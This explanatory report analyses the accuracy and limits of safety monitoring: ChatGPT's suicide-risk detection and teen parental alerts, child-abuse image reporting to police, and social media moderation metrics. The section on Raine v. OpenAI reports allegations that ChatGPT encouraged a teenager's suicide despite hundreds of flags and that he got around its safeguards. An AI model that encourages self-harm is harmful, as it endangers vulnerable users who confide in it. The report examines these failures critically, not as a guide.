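Signs of suicide risk are far more common than plans for an attack. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users then, so that was more than a million people a week. The same share of a billion users is 1.5 million, or 15,000 times the 100 attackers in the earlier example.

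Precision is much less of a problem at this base rate. A monitor that detects 80% of these users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 2.2 million people a week, and 55% of the flags would be correct. With the same error rates, about one in every 12,500 flags from a monitor for attackers would be correct.

Spending five minutes on each of the 2.2 million flags would take about 4,600 full-time reviewers, so OpenAI relies mostly on ChatGPT's own replies. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company trains the model to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States, and sends conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers. In 2025 the company said it did not report self-harm cases to the police because these conversations are so private.

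OpenAI has since found in its own tests that giving GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of safety-related context from earlier conversations improved its rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. These tests measure what the model writes, so they can't show whether more users then called a crisis line or fewer attempted suicide.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on April 11, 2025. AI Humanist's *I'll help you with it* recounts that his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had helped and encouraged him to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

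OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the product. The company had earlier acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long conversations, according to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*.

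These claims about the flags and the replies can both be true, because a system may detect the danger hundreds of times and respond each time with advice that the user ignores. Part of the problem is whether the system assesses single messages or whole accounts. If it treats every message separately, the 377th flag leads to the same response as the first. But 377 flags on one person's account are much stronger evidence of danger than one flag on each of 377 accounts, and they would justify a stronger response.

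Probably no one at OpenAI was looking for messages like Raine's, either. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. If that was still true in early 2025, no one used the accurate scores that Raine's messages received. An alert to his parents might have helped more than another crisis line number, since they lived with him and could have stepped in that day.

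### A test of parental alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Raine's death. A parent can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if automated systems and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. The alert gives only the information needed to support the teenager, and parents can't read the conversations. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and extended the alerts to eating disorders.

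The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July. After the launch it ran the same prompts again, for a total of more than 4,000. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the 450 prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders produced two alerts to parents. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

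The alerts' detection rate shouldn't be calculated as two out of 450, or even two out of 251, because one alert can cover a conversation with many prompts, and a message may call for a hotline number without being serious enough to tell a parent. It would be better to divide by the number of conversations that should have led to an alert.

In a separate test, testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent to talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and received no alerts. If there were 13 accounts and the alerts were working, the true detection rate for conversations like these is very unlikely to be above 21%, because a higher rate would produce at least one alert more than 95% of the time.

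OpenAI disputes that the alerts were switched on. It checks a parent's identity before linking two accounts, which can take several hours, and it told ABC News that most of the testing may have finished before this process was complete (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That is a weak answer if linking can take "several hours", but *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the institute also saw failures well after that period.

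In all its testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. But those older accounts were also the most likely to have finished linking, so OpenAI's explanation would also account for this pattern. The failures after the linking period support the institute's view, though how strongly depends on how many there were. If only three accounts were fully linked, the lack of alerts from them would be compatible with a detection rate as high as 63%.

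Testers should be able to settle the dispute easily by linking new accounts, waiting two days and repeating the conversations. In November, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, another nonprofit, reported that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all of its simulated crises. OpenAI's explanation about linking was public by then, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) does not state how long the accounts had been linked.

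The two sides also disagree about crisis lines. Fowler reports that when a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the August launch and 23% after it. In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI says its much larger data showed hotline resources appearing more often for users under 18. Both could be right, because total hotline mentions can rise when more teenagers discuss a crisis, even if the share of those conversations that include a hotline falls. The share is the better measure, and OpenAI's reply doesn't give it.

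Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, but it also campaigns for stricter protection of children, so it has incentives both to favor and to criticize these companies. More importantly, its results don't include a false alarm rate for the alerts. Teenagers would soon stop confiding in a chatbot that often alerted their parents without good reason.

Even if detection were perfect, alerts would reach only some families. In one test, the institute's staff sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, with strong hints that the users were teenagers. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. OpenAI says that moving an account requires several signals and can take up to two weeks. If OpenAI treats 70% of teenagers in crisis as teenagers, and a fifth of their accounts are linked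 to a parent, only 140 out of 1,000 teenagers in crisis have a parent who could receive an alert. At a detection rate of 21%, about 29 of those parents would get one.

### The dispute over lower thresholds

People who want companies to report more users argue that the companies have a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Edelson's case against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge is similar because employees had read the messages, some were worried enough to want to call the police, and eight people died. A needless police visit is unpleasant but hard to compare with a death.

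The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and has perhaps a few dozen patients. OpenAI's reviewers see only text, from a pool of a billion users, so the same willingness to report would lead to far more mistakes. Still, the company has a stronger duty once a reviewer has read a specific threat than when a classifier has only produced a high score.

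Opponents of lower thresholds for referring users to the police worry about privacy and the effects of police visits. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. A visit can reveal a user's private thoughts to their family, and a mistaken report may stay in police records. Too many weak reports may leave officers less time for serious ones, as has happened with automated reports of child sexual abuse material.

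The effect on people who need help is harder to judge. If fear of the police led 1% of the 1.5 million users who show signs of being suicidal to stop talking to ChatGPT about suicide, 15,000 people a week would no longer see its advice to call a crisis line. That would be a loss if the conversations help them. If Raine's parents are right about what ChatGPT told him, stopping might have been safer for a user like him. Estimating the harm from lost trust therefore requires knowing how the conversations affect people.

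The case for a lower threshold is strongest where a mistake does little damage. Showing a crisis line number requires only slight evidence, telling a parent requires more, partly because some teenagers are in distress over a parent, and sending the police requires the most. OpenAI could reasonably lower all three thresholds after Tumbler Ridge, but no one outside the company can tell whether it has lowered the police threshold too far or not far enough without knowing the outcomes of its referrals.

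OpenAI announced in April that it would let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need support. This avoids much of the privacy objection, because the user agrees in advance. It is more likely to help prevent suicide than violence, since someone planning an attack has little reason to name a person who might stop it.

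## Reports of child sexual abuse material to police

US law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of, whereas OpenAI can choose whether to tell the police about a user who seems violent. The CSAM reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, has run since 1998. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. Nobody knows how much material the companies miss, and much of what they find never leads to an investigation.

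### From an upload to a child made safe

A company usually starts by comparing each uploaded image with a list of known abuse images. Its software converts the image into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and looks for the same or a very similar hash on the list. A classifier can then estimate whether the images without a match show abuse. OpenAI says it uses both methods, with a list and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn.

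Staff may then review what the software has flagged. Runway, an AI company, checks every flag by hand and sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Five companies together sent over three quarters of all reports, an average of more than three million each, so manual review is a much bigger job for them.

NCMEC analyses the files, tries to work out where the offence took place, and passes the report to police there. Investigators check whether it describes a crime under their own law and try to identify a suspect, often from the internet (IP) address used for the upload. Local officers can question someone, search a home or find a child only after these steps.

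The worldwide figures below come from NCMEC. The German figures come from a 2025 joint release by the interior ministry (BMI), the federal police (BKA) and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM), and from BKA president Holger Münch in heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

| Stage | Number | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the CyberTipline | 21.3 million | Worldwide, 2025 |
| Reports that NCMEC escalated as urgent | over 53,000 | Worldwide, 2025 |
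| NCMEC reports that reached the BKA | 205,728 | Germany, 2024 |
| Reports relevant under German criminal law | 106,353 | Germany, 2024 |
| Cases that the BKA forwarded to state authorities | about 16,000 | Germany, 2024 |

About one report in 400 was urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. In Germany, 52% of the reports were relevant to the police, and the number of forwarded cases equaled 8% of the number of reports. More than 8% of the reports may have been useful, because one case can combine several reports about the same person.

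Münch also said that 75% of leads identify a suspect. If this applied to all 106,353 relevant reports, about 80,000 would have identified a suspect, or five for every case forwarded. Either cases often combine many reports, or Münch was counting a narrower group of leads.

None of these figures measures how many children were made safe. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026), in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, asked the German government on behalf of the AfD party how many of the 106,353 reports had led to an investigation, a search, or a charge or conviction, and how the BKA measures its success. Answers to these questions would be much better evidence of harm prevented than the number of reports.

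### Known images and new ones

Matching rarely flags a harmless image, because a false alarm requires either a fingerprint, or hash, almost the same as one on the list or a mistake in the list. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. But matching can't find an image that nobody has put on the list.

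A classifier can find new abusive images, but it has to estimate age and context from appearance. A family photo from the beach or a picture of a young-looking adult may get a high score. Abusive images are also so rare among ordinary uploads that even a very low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose people upload 100 million images to a service, including 1,000 known abuse images and 200 new ones. Matching finds 950 of the known images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10 million, so it raises 10 false alarms and has a precision of 99%. The classifier finds 160 of the new images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000, so it raises about 10,000 false alarms and has a precision of 1.6%. It could wrongly flag only one harmless image in 625,000 for half of its flags to be correct.

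The classifier may still find the more urgent cases, because a new image is more likely than a known one to show a child whose abuse is still going on. Known images often show abuse that ended years ago. NCMEC gives the example of one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives.

Companies also submit many copies. Only 21.2 million of the 55.7 million images and videos they submitted in 2025 were unique. NCMEC uses matching to recognise copies automatically, so its staff can focus on newer material. Companies can use a classifier's scores to decide what to review first. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists a Google tool that assigns each image a review priority.

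### Accurate reports that police can't use

More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. These reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim, so the police had nobody to look for. Finding the images was still worthwhile if Amazon then removed them from its data.

The Amazon reports also distort the statistics on AI, because they make up nearly three quarters of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI. About 182,000 of the rest concerned offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

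More than 10% of company reports didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Zoom, Grindr and X.AI, where more than half of reports had this problem. In early 2026, it noted significant improvements from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI, which allowed more of their reports to lead to police referrals or requests to remove the material. Companies can make this kind of improvement without a better detector.

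According to ThreatCluster, a site that summarises security news, the US Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, that sent about 17 million reports, many without details that investigators need. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes changes meant to help investigators act on reports more quickly.

A report can be detailed and still describe nothing illegal in the country that receives it. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) says that the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day in mid-2026, and that about half weren't criminally relevant. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, calls that half false reports.

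That description may understate the detectors' accuracy. A company that reports under American law and its own rules may correctly identify an image that German law doesn't prohibit. The BKA's figures don't separate these reports from ones in which software or a reviewer misjudged the image. In both cases, the police can't use the report and may have received somebody's private pictures.

Other reports describe a serious crime, but police can't identify a suspect because the internet provider no longer has a record of who was using the IP address. Münch expects the share of leads that identify a suspect to rise from 75% to 95% if providers have to keep these records for three months. Without that change, detectors would have to produce 27% more leads of the same quality to identify as many suspects. The 95% is a forecast by an official who wants the change. Providers would also have to store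 records about all their customers, nearly all of them innocent. The German government has pushed for such a law, according to DW, and Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt argues that police need these records to identify offenders.

### What OpenAI's new classifier improves

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects new child sexual abuse images, free to organisations that it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that these organisations must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST makes free software for this purpose.

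Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images its users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, then:

new precision = old precision ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.92 × old precision

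This fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The effect on false alarms depends on the old tool's precision. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the old tool flagged 10,000 images and the new one flags 5,200.

| Old precision | New precision | Abusive images found | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 500 | 9,500 | 4,700 |
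| 30% | 58% | 3,000 | 7,000 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 96% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 |

In every row, reviewers look at 4,800 fewer images. At 30 seconds each, that saves 40 hours of work. But reviewers still see as much abuse, because all the images removed from their queue are false alarms.

If reviewers were already reading every flag and judging it correctly, NCMEC would receive the same reports as before. The gain is much larger at a company whose reviewers can't keep up. Suppose the old precision was 30% and staff have time for only 5,200 images. They would find about 1,560 abusive images by reading the old tool's flags in no particular order, compared with all 3,000 using the new tool.

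Early tests by other companies also look promising, but they measured different things. Reviewers at fal, an AI company, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That figure doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier scored too low to flag with high confidence. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a company may decide not to ban a user even when the flag is correct.

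The classifier also performs much worse on images of Black children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups.

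Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures, since the developers of competing classifiers haven't published similar evaluations. We therefore can't tell whether those classifiers protect Black children any better.

The published results do not include any arrests, identified victims or children made safe. OpenAI introduced the classifier only in November, so it is too early to expect many such outcomes. But finding twice as many new images does little for the children in them if the police have no time to investigate.

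### When more investigators would do more good

In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo compares better prediction with helping more people. Perdomo's paper (2023) calculates a prediction-access ratio, which *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) also uses:

prediction-access ratio = benefit from a given increase in capacity ÷ benefit from a given improvement in prediction

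If the ratio is 2, the extra capacity does twice as much good as the better predictor, so it is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much.

Suppose a police unit receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 1,000 could lead officers to a child in danger. It has enough staff to investigate 500. The table compares a unit that already selects its cases fairly well with one that selects them at random. All the figures are invented.

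| | Selects fairly well | Selects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Children found in 500 investigations | 200 | 50 |
| Extra children found with better prediction | 50 | 50 |
| Extra children found with 250 more investigations | 75 | 25 |
| Prediction-access ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The unit that selects reports well gains more from extra investigators. Its extra investigations would concern less promising reports, but 30% of them would still find a child. Only 10% would at the other unit, so better prediction does twice as much good there.

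A perfect predictor couldn't make up for the lack of staff at either unit. With 500 investigations and 1,000 children to find, the unit could find at most half of them. More generally, if a unit can investigate a share α of its reports, and a larger share β would each lead to a child, the unit can find at most α/β of those children, even with perfect prediction.

Perdomo finds that the ratio is almost always higher when the benefit is all or nothing, such as getting a job, than when it comes in degrees. Finding a child is closer to all or nothing, which favours hiring investigators. But the formulas come from a simplified statistical model and don't cover everything a police unit could improve. More complete reports or longer storage of IP addresses could help more than either option.

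It is hard to say which unit in the table is more like the BKA. Its officers are already overwhelmed by the number of reports, according to heise online, and relevant reports rose by about 19%, from 89,336 in 2023 to 106,353 in 2024 (Bundestag, 2025). If police staffing didn't grow as fast, each officer had more relevant reports to deal with on average. This suggests capacity is a serious limit, but estimating the ratio would require knowing how often an investigation finds a child.

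### The case for broad detection

A young child who is abused at home may have no safe way to tell anyone, and an image online may be the only sign that reaches an outsider. A correct report of that image is very likely to identify a case that would otherwise have been missed. NCMEC's reports for 2025 also include more than 800 in which an offender had travelled to meet a child in person.

Missing an urgent case is so serious that many useless reports may be acceptable. If each report took an hour to check and one in 400 was urgent, finding each urgent case would take 400 hours. Few people would consider that too much if it usually led to a child's rescue. Some of the work can also help without an arrest. In 2025, NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices about images and text concerning abused children, and images and videos came down after an average of 2.6 days.

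But the average doesn't show whether companies should lower their thresholds further. The extra reports would come from images with lower scores, so perhaps only one in 10,000 would be urgent. If the police couldn't quickly separate the extra reports from the rest, they would also have to delay work on better ones.

Broad detection also has limited coverage. UBSKM's *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of child sexual abuse happens in the immediate family and around half among neighbours, acquaintances and others in the child's wider circle. Much of this abuse probably never produces an image that a company could scan.

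### Innocent users and the EU dispute

Scanning private messages intrudes on everyone who sends them, including the vast majority who never share an illegal image. A false report can expose someone's intimate pictures to company reviewers and the police. Vogtschmidt objects that some of those pictures come from minors, whom scanning is supposed to protect.

Minors can also become suspects. In 2025, German police identified 34,819 suspects in cases involving images of child abuse, and 15,161 of them (44%) were under 18. These figures cover all investigations, including those that didn't start with a company's report. UBSKM says that many of these minors filmed themselves or passed images on without thinking. Help from a parent or teacher may be better for a teenager who shares a picture than a criminal investigation.

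Police can make errors too. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child sexual abuse images because of two legal YouTube videos. The police evidently hadn't checked the videos, and they admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked about it.

The EU's ePrivacy directive forbids companies from monitoring messages without users' consent. A temporary exception had allowed voluntary scanning since 2021, but in March 2026 the European Parliament voted against extending it, and it expired on April 3. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports if it lapsed.

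The number of reports instead dropped only slightly, and the BKA said that the number normally varies a good deal and that it saw no clear connection with the change in the law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, and companies now rely on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. As of June 25, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, was trying to revive the exception despite the vote.

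The figures show that the number of reports didn't depend on the exception in the first months. Meister concludes that they prove the exception unnecessary. But large companies kept scanning, so the figures can't show what would happen if scanning stopped, or whether courts will accept the companies' other legal grounds.

Even a large fall in reports wouldn't necessarily mean that children were less protected, because about half the reports that reach the BKA aren't criminally relevant. A much better test would compare how many victims and suspects the police identified before and after companies stopped scanning.

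## Social media moderation: removals, views and what users experience

A report of child sexual abuse material protects a child only if the police act on it. But a platform can itself prevent much of the harm from hate speech, bullying or violent footage, by deleting the post or showing it to fewer people. That harm comes mainly from people seeing the post, so deleting it does little good once most of its audience has seen it. Yet many of the figures platforms publish count removals rather than what users saw.

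### From score to removal or appeal

A classifier estimates how likely new posts are to break the platform's rules. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, describes how the company used these scores in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. If the score was very high, Facebook deleted the post automatically. If it was lower, Facebook could show the post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Users could also report posts that the software had missed.

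Facebook had several thresholds and took milder action on posts with lower scores. It kept the threshold for automatic removal high because people who describe or condemn hate speech often use the same words as those who spread it. Users can appeal when their post is deleted by mistake, but they often don't know when a post is shown to fewer people.

### Three published measures

The simplest measure is the number of removals. Facebook removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and 22.1 million in the third, according to Fortune (2020). The small drop could mean that users posted less hate speech, that Facebook missed more of it or that Facebook wrongly removed fewer posts.

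The other two measures are shares:

proactive rate = removals the platform found before a user reported them ÷ all removals

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ all views

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure to over 97% in 2021. But a platform can have a rate that high and still leave most hate speech up. Suppose users write 100,000 hateful posts and the platform deletes 5,000 of them, 4,850 of which it finds before anyone reports them. Its proactive rate is 97%, although 95% of the hateful posts stay up. If it then stopped acting on user reports, it would delete 150 fewer posts and its proactive rate would rise to 100%.

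Internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen in 2021 suggest that Facebook was close to this example. According to Gizmodo, a company research team estimated in March 2021 that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3–5% of hate speech views. For content that broke the rules on violence and incitement, the systems removed about 0.6%. An employee thought it would be "very difficult" to get beyond 10% to 20%, according to Daily Maverick.

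Facebook replied that the low figure covered only automatic removals. It left out posts that human reviewers deleted and posts that the company demoted, or showed to fewer people. The objection is fair, but Facebook declined to say what share of hate speech it had demoted, so outsiders couldn't work out the total.

Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence matters most. The prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months, to 0.05% of views. Prevalence is the better measure of harm because it includes what the platform missed and gives more weight to posts that many people saw. But it counts a death threat and an insult equally, and it falls if users simply look at more harmless posts. It also depends on the platform's own rules, so a company can lower it by loosening them.

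### From a share of views to a share of users

Even at a prevalence of 0.05%, users can have a high chance of seeing a hateful post because they see so many posts. If a user sees 1,000 posts a week and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being hateful, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 39%, in one week and 86% over four weeks.

Hateful posts probably reach some users far more than others. If a tenth of users received all of them, each of those users would see about five a week and the other users would see none, but prevalence would still be 0.05%. Facebook told Fortune in 2020 that outsiders shouldn't use prevalence to make assumptions about the average user. That is correct, but it also means a low prevalence can't show that the average user, let alone the worst-affected one, has a good experience.

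In 2021, Instagram surveyed users about their experiences over the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, worked on the internal survey. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that 26% of users under 16 recalled a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity, and that 13% had received unwanted sexual advances.

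The 26% is in the same range as the calculated 39%. This may be a coincidence, since teenagers may forget some posts and may count hostility that Instagram's rules allow. The two methods differ more on unwanted advances, because a private message that distresses someone without breaking a rule doesn't count towards prevalence.

Newer research finds even wider exposure. *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* cites evidence that more than three in four young people report having seen online hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) cites global surveys in which nearly two thirds of internet users say they often encounter it. These surveys don't measure exposure on a single platform in a single week, so they can't confirm or refute a company's prevalence figure. Users of a platform with a prevalence of 0.05% could easily give answers like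 these.

### An outside audit of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues measured removals without relying on a company's figures. They started from all 375 million public tweets posted on September 21, 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and had native speakers of eight languages label a sample of 540,000. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

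Even the 20% that had disappeared overstates how much hate Twitter removed, because many harmless tweets had also disappeared, for instance because users deleted them. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a hateful tweet was at most about 3 percentage points more likely to disappear than a comparable harmless one. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Most of the hateful tweets that disappeared would therefore probably have done so without any action against hate.

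The classifiers ranked tweets well and weren't the main obstacle. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. But if Twitter had deleted that whole group, fewer than one in 20 of the deleted tweets would have been hateful, and many of the rest would have been merely rude. Software could therefore select tweets for people to review, but it couldn't reliably decide which to delete.

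Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators first read the tweets that were most likely to be hateful and were spreading fastest. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% for English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers used likes and other early engagement in place of views, and assumed that moderators acted soon after a tweet appeared. They also made cautious assumptions about how much work each review takes, so the true cost could be lower.

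### Content half-life and the delay before removal

How soon moderators need to act depends on how quickly a post spreads. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, gauge this speed by a post's half-life, the time it takes to draw half of all its direct responses. They cite half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube.

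In their model, a harmful post leads directly to n harmful posts on average, and each of those leads to n more. If n is below 1, the total, including the original, is 1 + n + n² + …, which equals 1/(1 − n). If moderators delete every harmful post after a fixed delay, each one has time to cause only m others, and the total falls to 1/(1 − m). The share of harm prevented is:

harm reduction = (n − m) ÷ (1 − m)

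For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, the typical value of n was 0.75 and the half-life was 7.5 minutes. Without moderation, one harmful post therefore grows into four, counting the original. The model gives these results for different delays:

| Delay before removal | Posts each one causes directly | Total harmful posts | Harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.75 | 4.0 | – |
| 7.5 minutes | 0.375 | 1.6 | 60% |
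| 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 | 29% |

Removal after 24 hours, the limit that Schneider and Rizoiu take from EU rules, still prevents 29% of the harm, even though the half-life is only minutes. This is because about 14% of the direct responses arrive after the first day, and each prevented post would have led to more. Removal prevents less harm when posts spread less. For #americafirst, where n was 0.44, removal after 24 hours prevents only 13%.

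The 29% reduction depends heavily on the assumption that moderators also delete every harmful response after 24 hours. If they delete only the original post, the reduction is about 10%. If they find only a fifth of harmful posts, but delete those on time, it is about 8%. The model counts further posts rather than views, and it assumes that harmful posts spread the same way as other posts on the same topic.

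Randomised trials at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, also suggest that delay matters. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, Nextdoor hid an offensive comment only after a user had reported it and a model had scored it as likely to break the rules. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%, probably because many people had read them before anyone reported them. In the second, software scored posts almost as soon as users wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

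The two figures aren't quite comparable. The first trial counted comments as offensive if a user had reported them, while the second used the same classifier that decided what to hide. The 95% therefore leaves out any offensive posts that the classifier missed.

Neither trial found any effect on how often people visited the site, how much they read or how many offensive posts they wrote. Hiding posts seems to protect the people who would have seen them, but not to change anyone's behaviour. That may still be worthwhile, but the trials didn't include a survey of how users felt. In an earlier Facebook study cited by Grüning and Katsaros, people were less likely to write similar comments after the company deleted one of theirs and told them, whereas hiding comments had no significant effect.

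### Meta's decision to remove less

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would delete fewer posts by mistake. Its software would look mainly for illegal and severe violations, and the company would act on milder ones only after a user reported them. Meta would also require more confidence before deleting anything. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff", according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

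Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop at more than 75%. Worldwide, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

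The digital rights group SMEX argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta looked for fewer violations. A simple calculation supports this. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong, so if that share fell from 20%, the top of Meta's estimate, to 10%, mistakes would fall by half. To cut them by three quarters, Meta would also have to halve removals. The calculation is rough for the United States because the 10% is a worldwide figure, but Meta confirms that it acted on less content in many policy areas. It probably also became more accurate.

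Meta's main defence is that prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest exception:

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
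| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

For a user who sees 1,000 posts a week, the chance of seeing violent content at least once that week would rise from about 48% to 87%, if views are independent, even though these changes look small as percentages of views.

It is much harder to say how much of the rise came from the new policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of that quarter's increase to changes in how reviewers label the samples used to measure prevalence, so users may have seen little more violence than before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which could again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Meta could solve this by having reviewers label one old sample under both methods and publishing the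 difference.

Prevalence can also fall under the new approach. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used language models to find content its older systems had missed.

Measurements from outside Meta look worse for the company. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) describes a sharp rise in violent threats against members of Congress. The two articles appeared within a day of each other and may describe the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

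Abusive comments to politicians can rise sharply while overall prevalence stays stable, because they make up a tiny share of what people view on Facebook. Meta also loosened its rules in 2025, and hateful comments that the new rules allow no longer count towards prevalence. But political events may have increased abuse whatever Meta did, and comparing one platform before and after the change can't separate the two causes. Meta rejects claims that its policy led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

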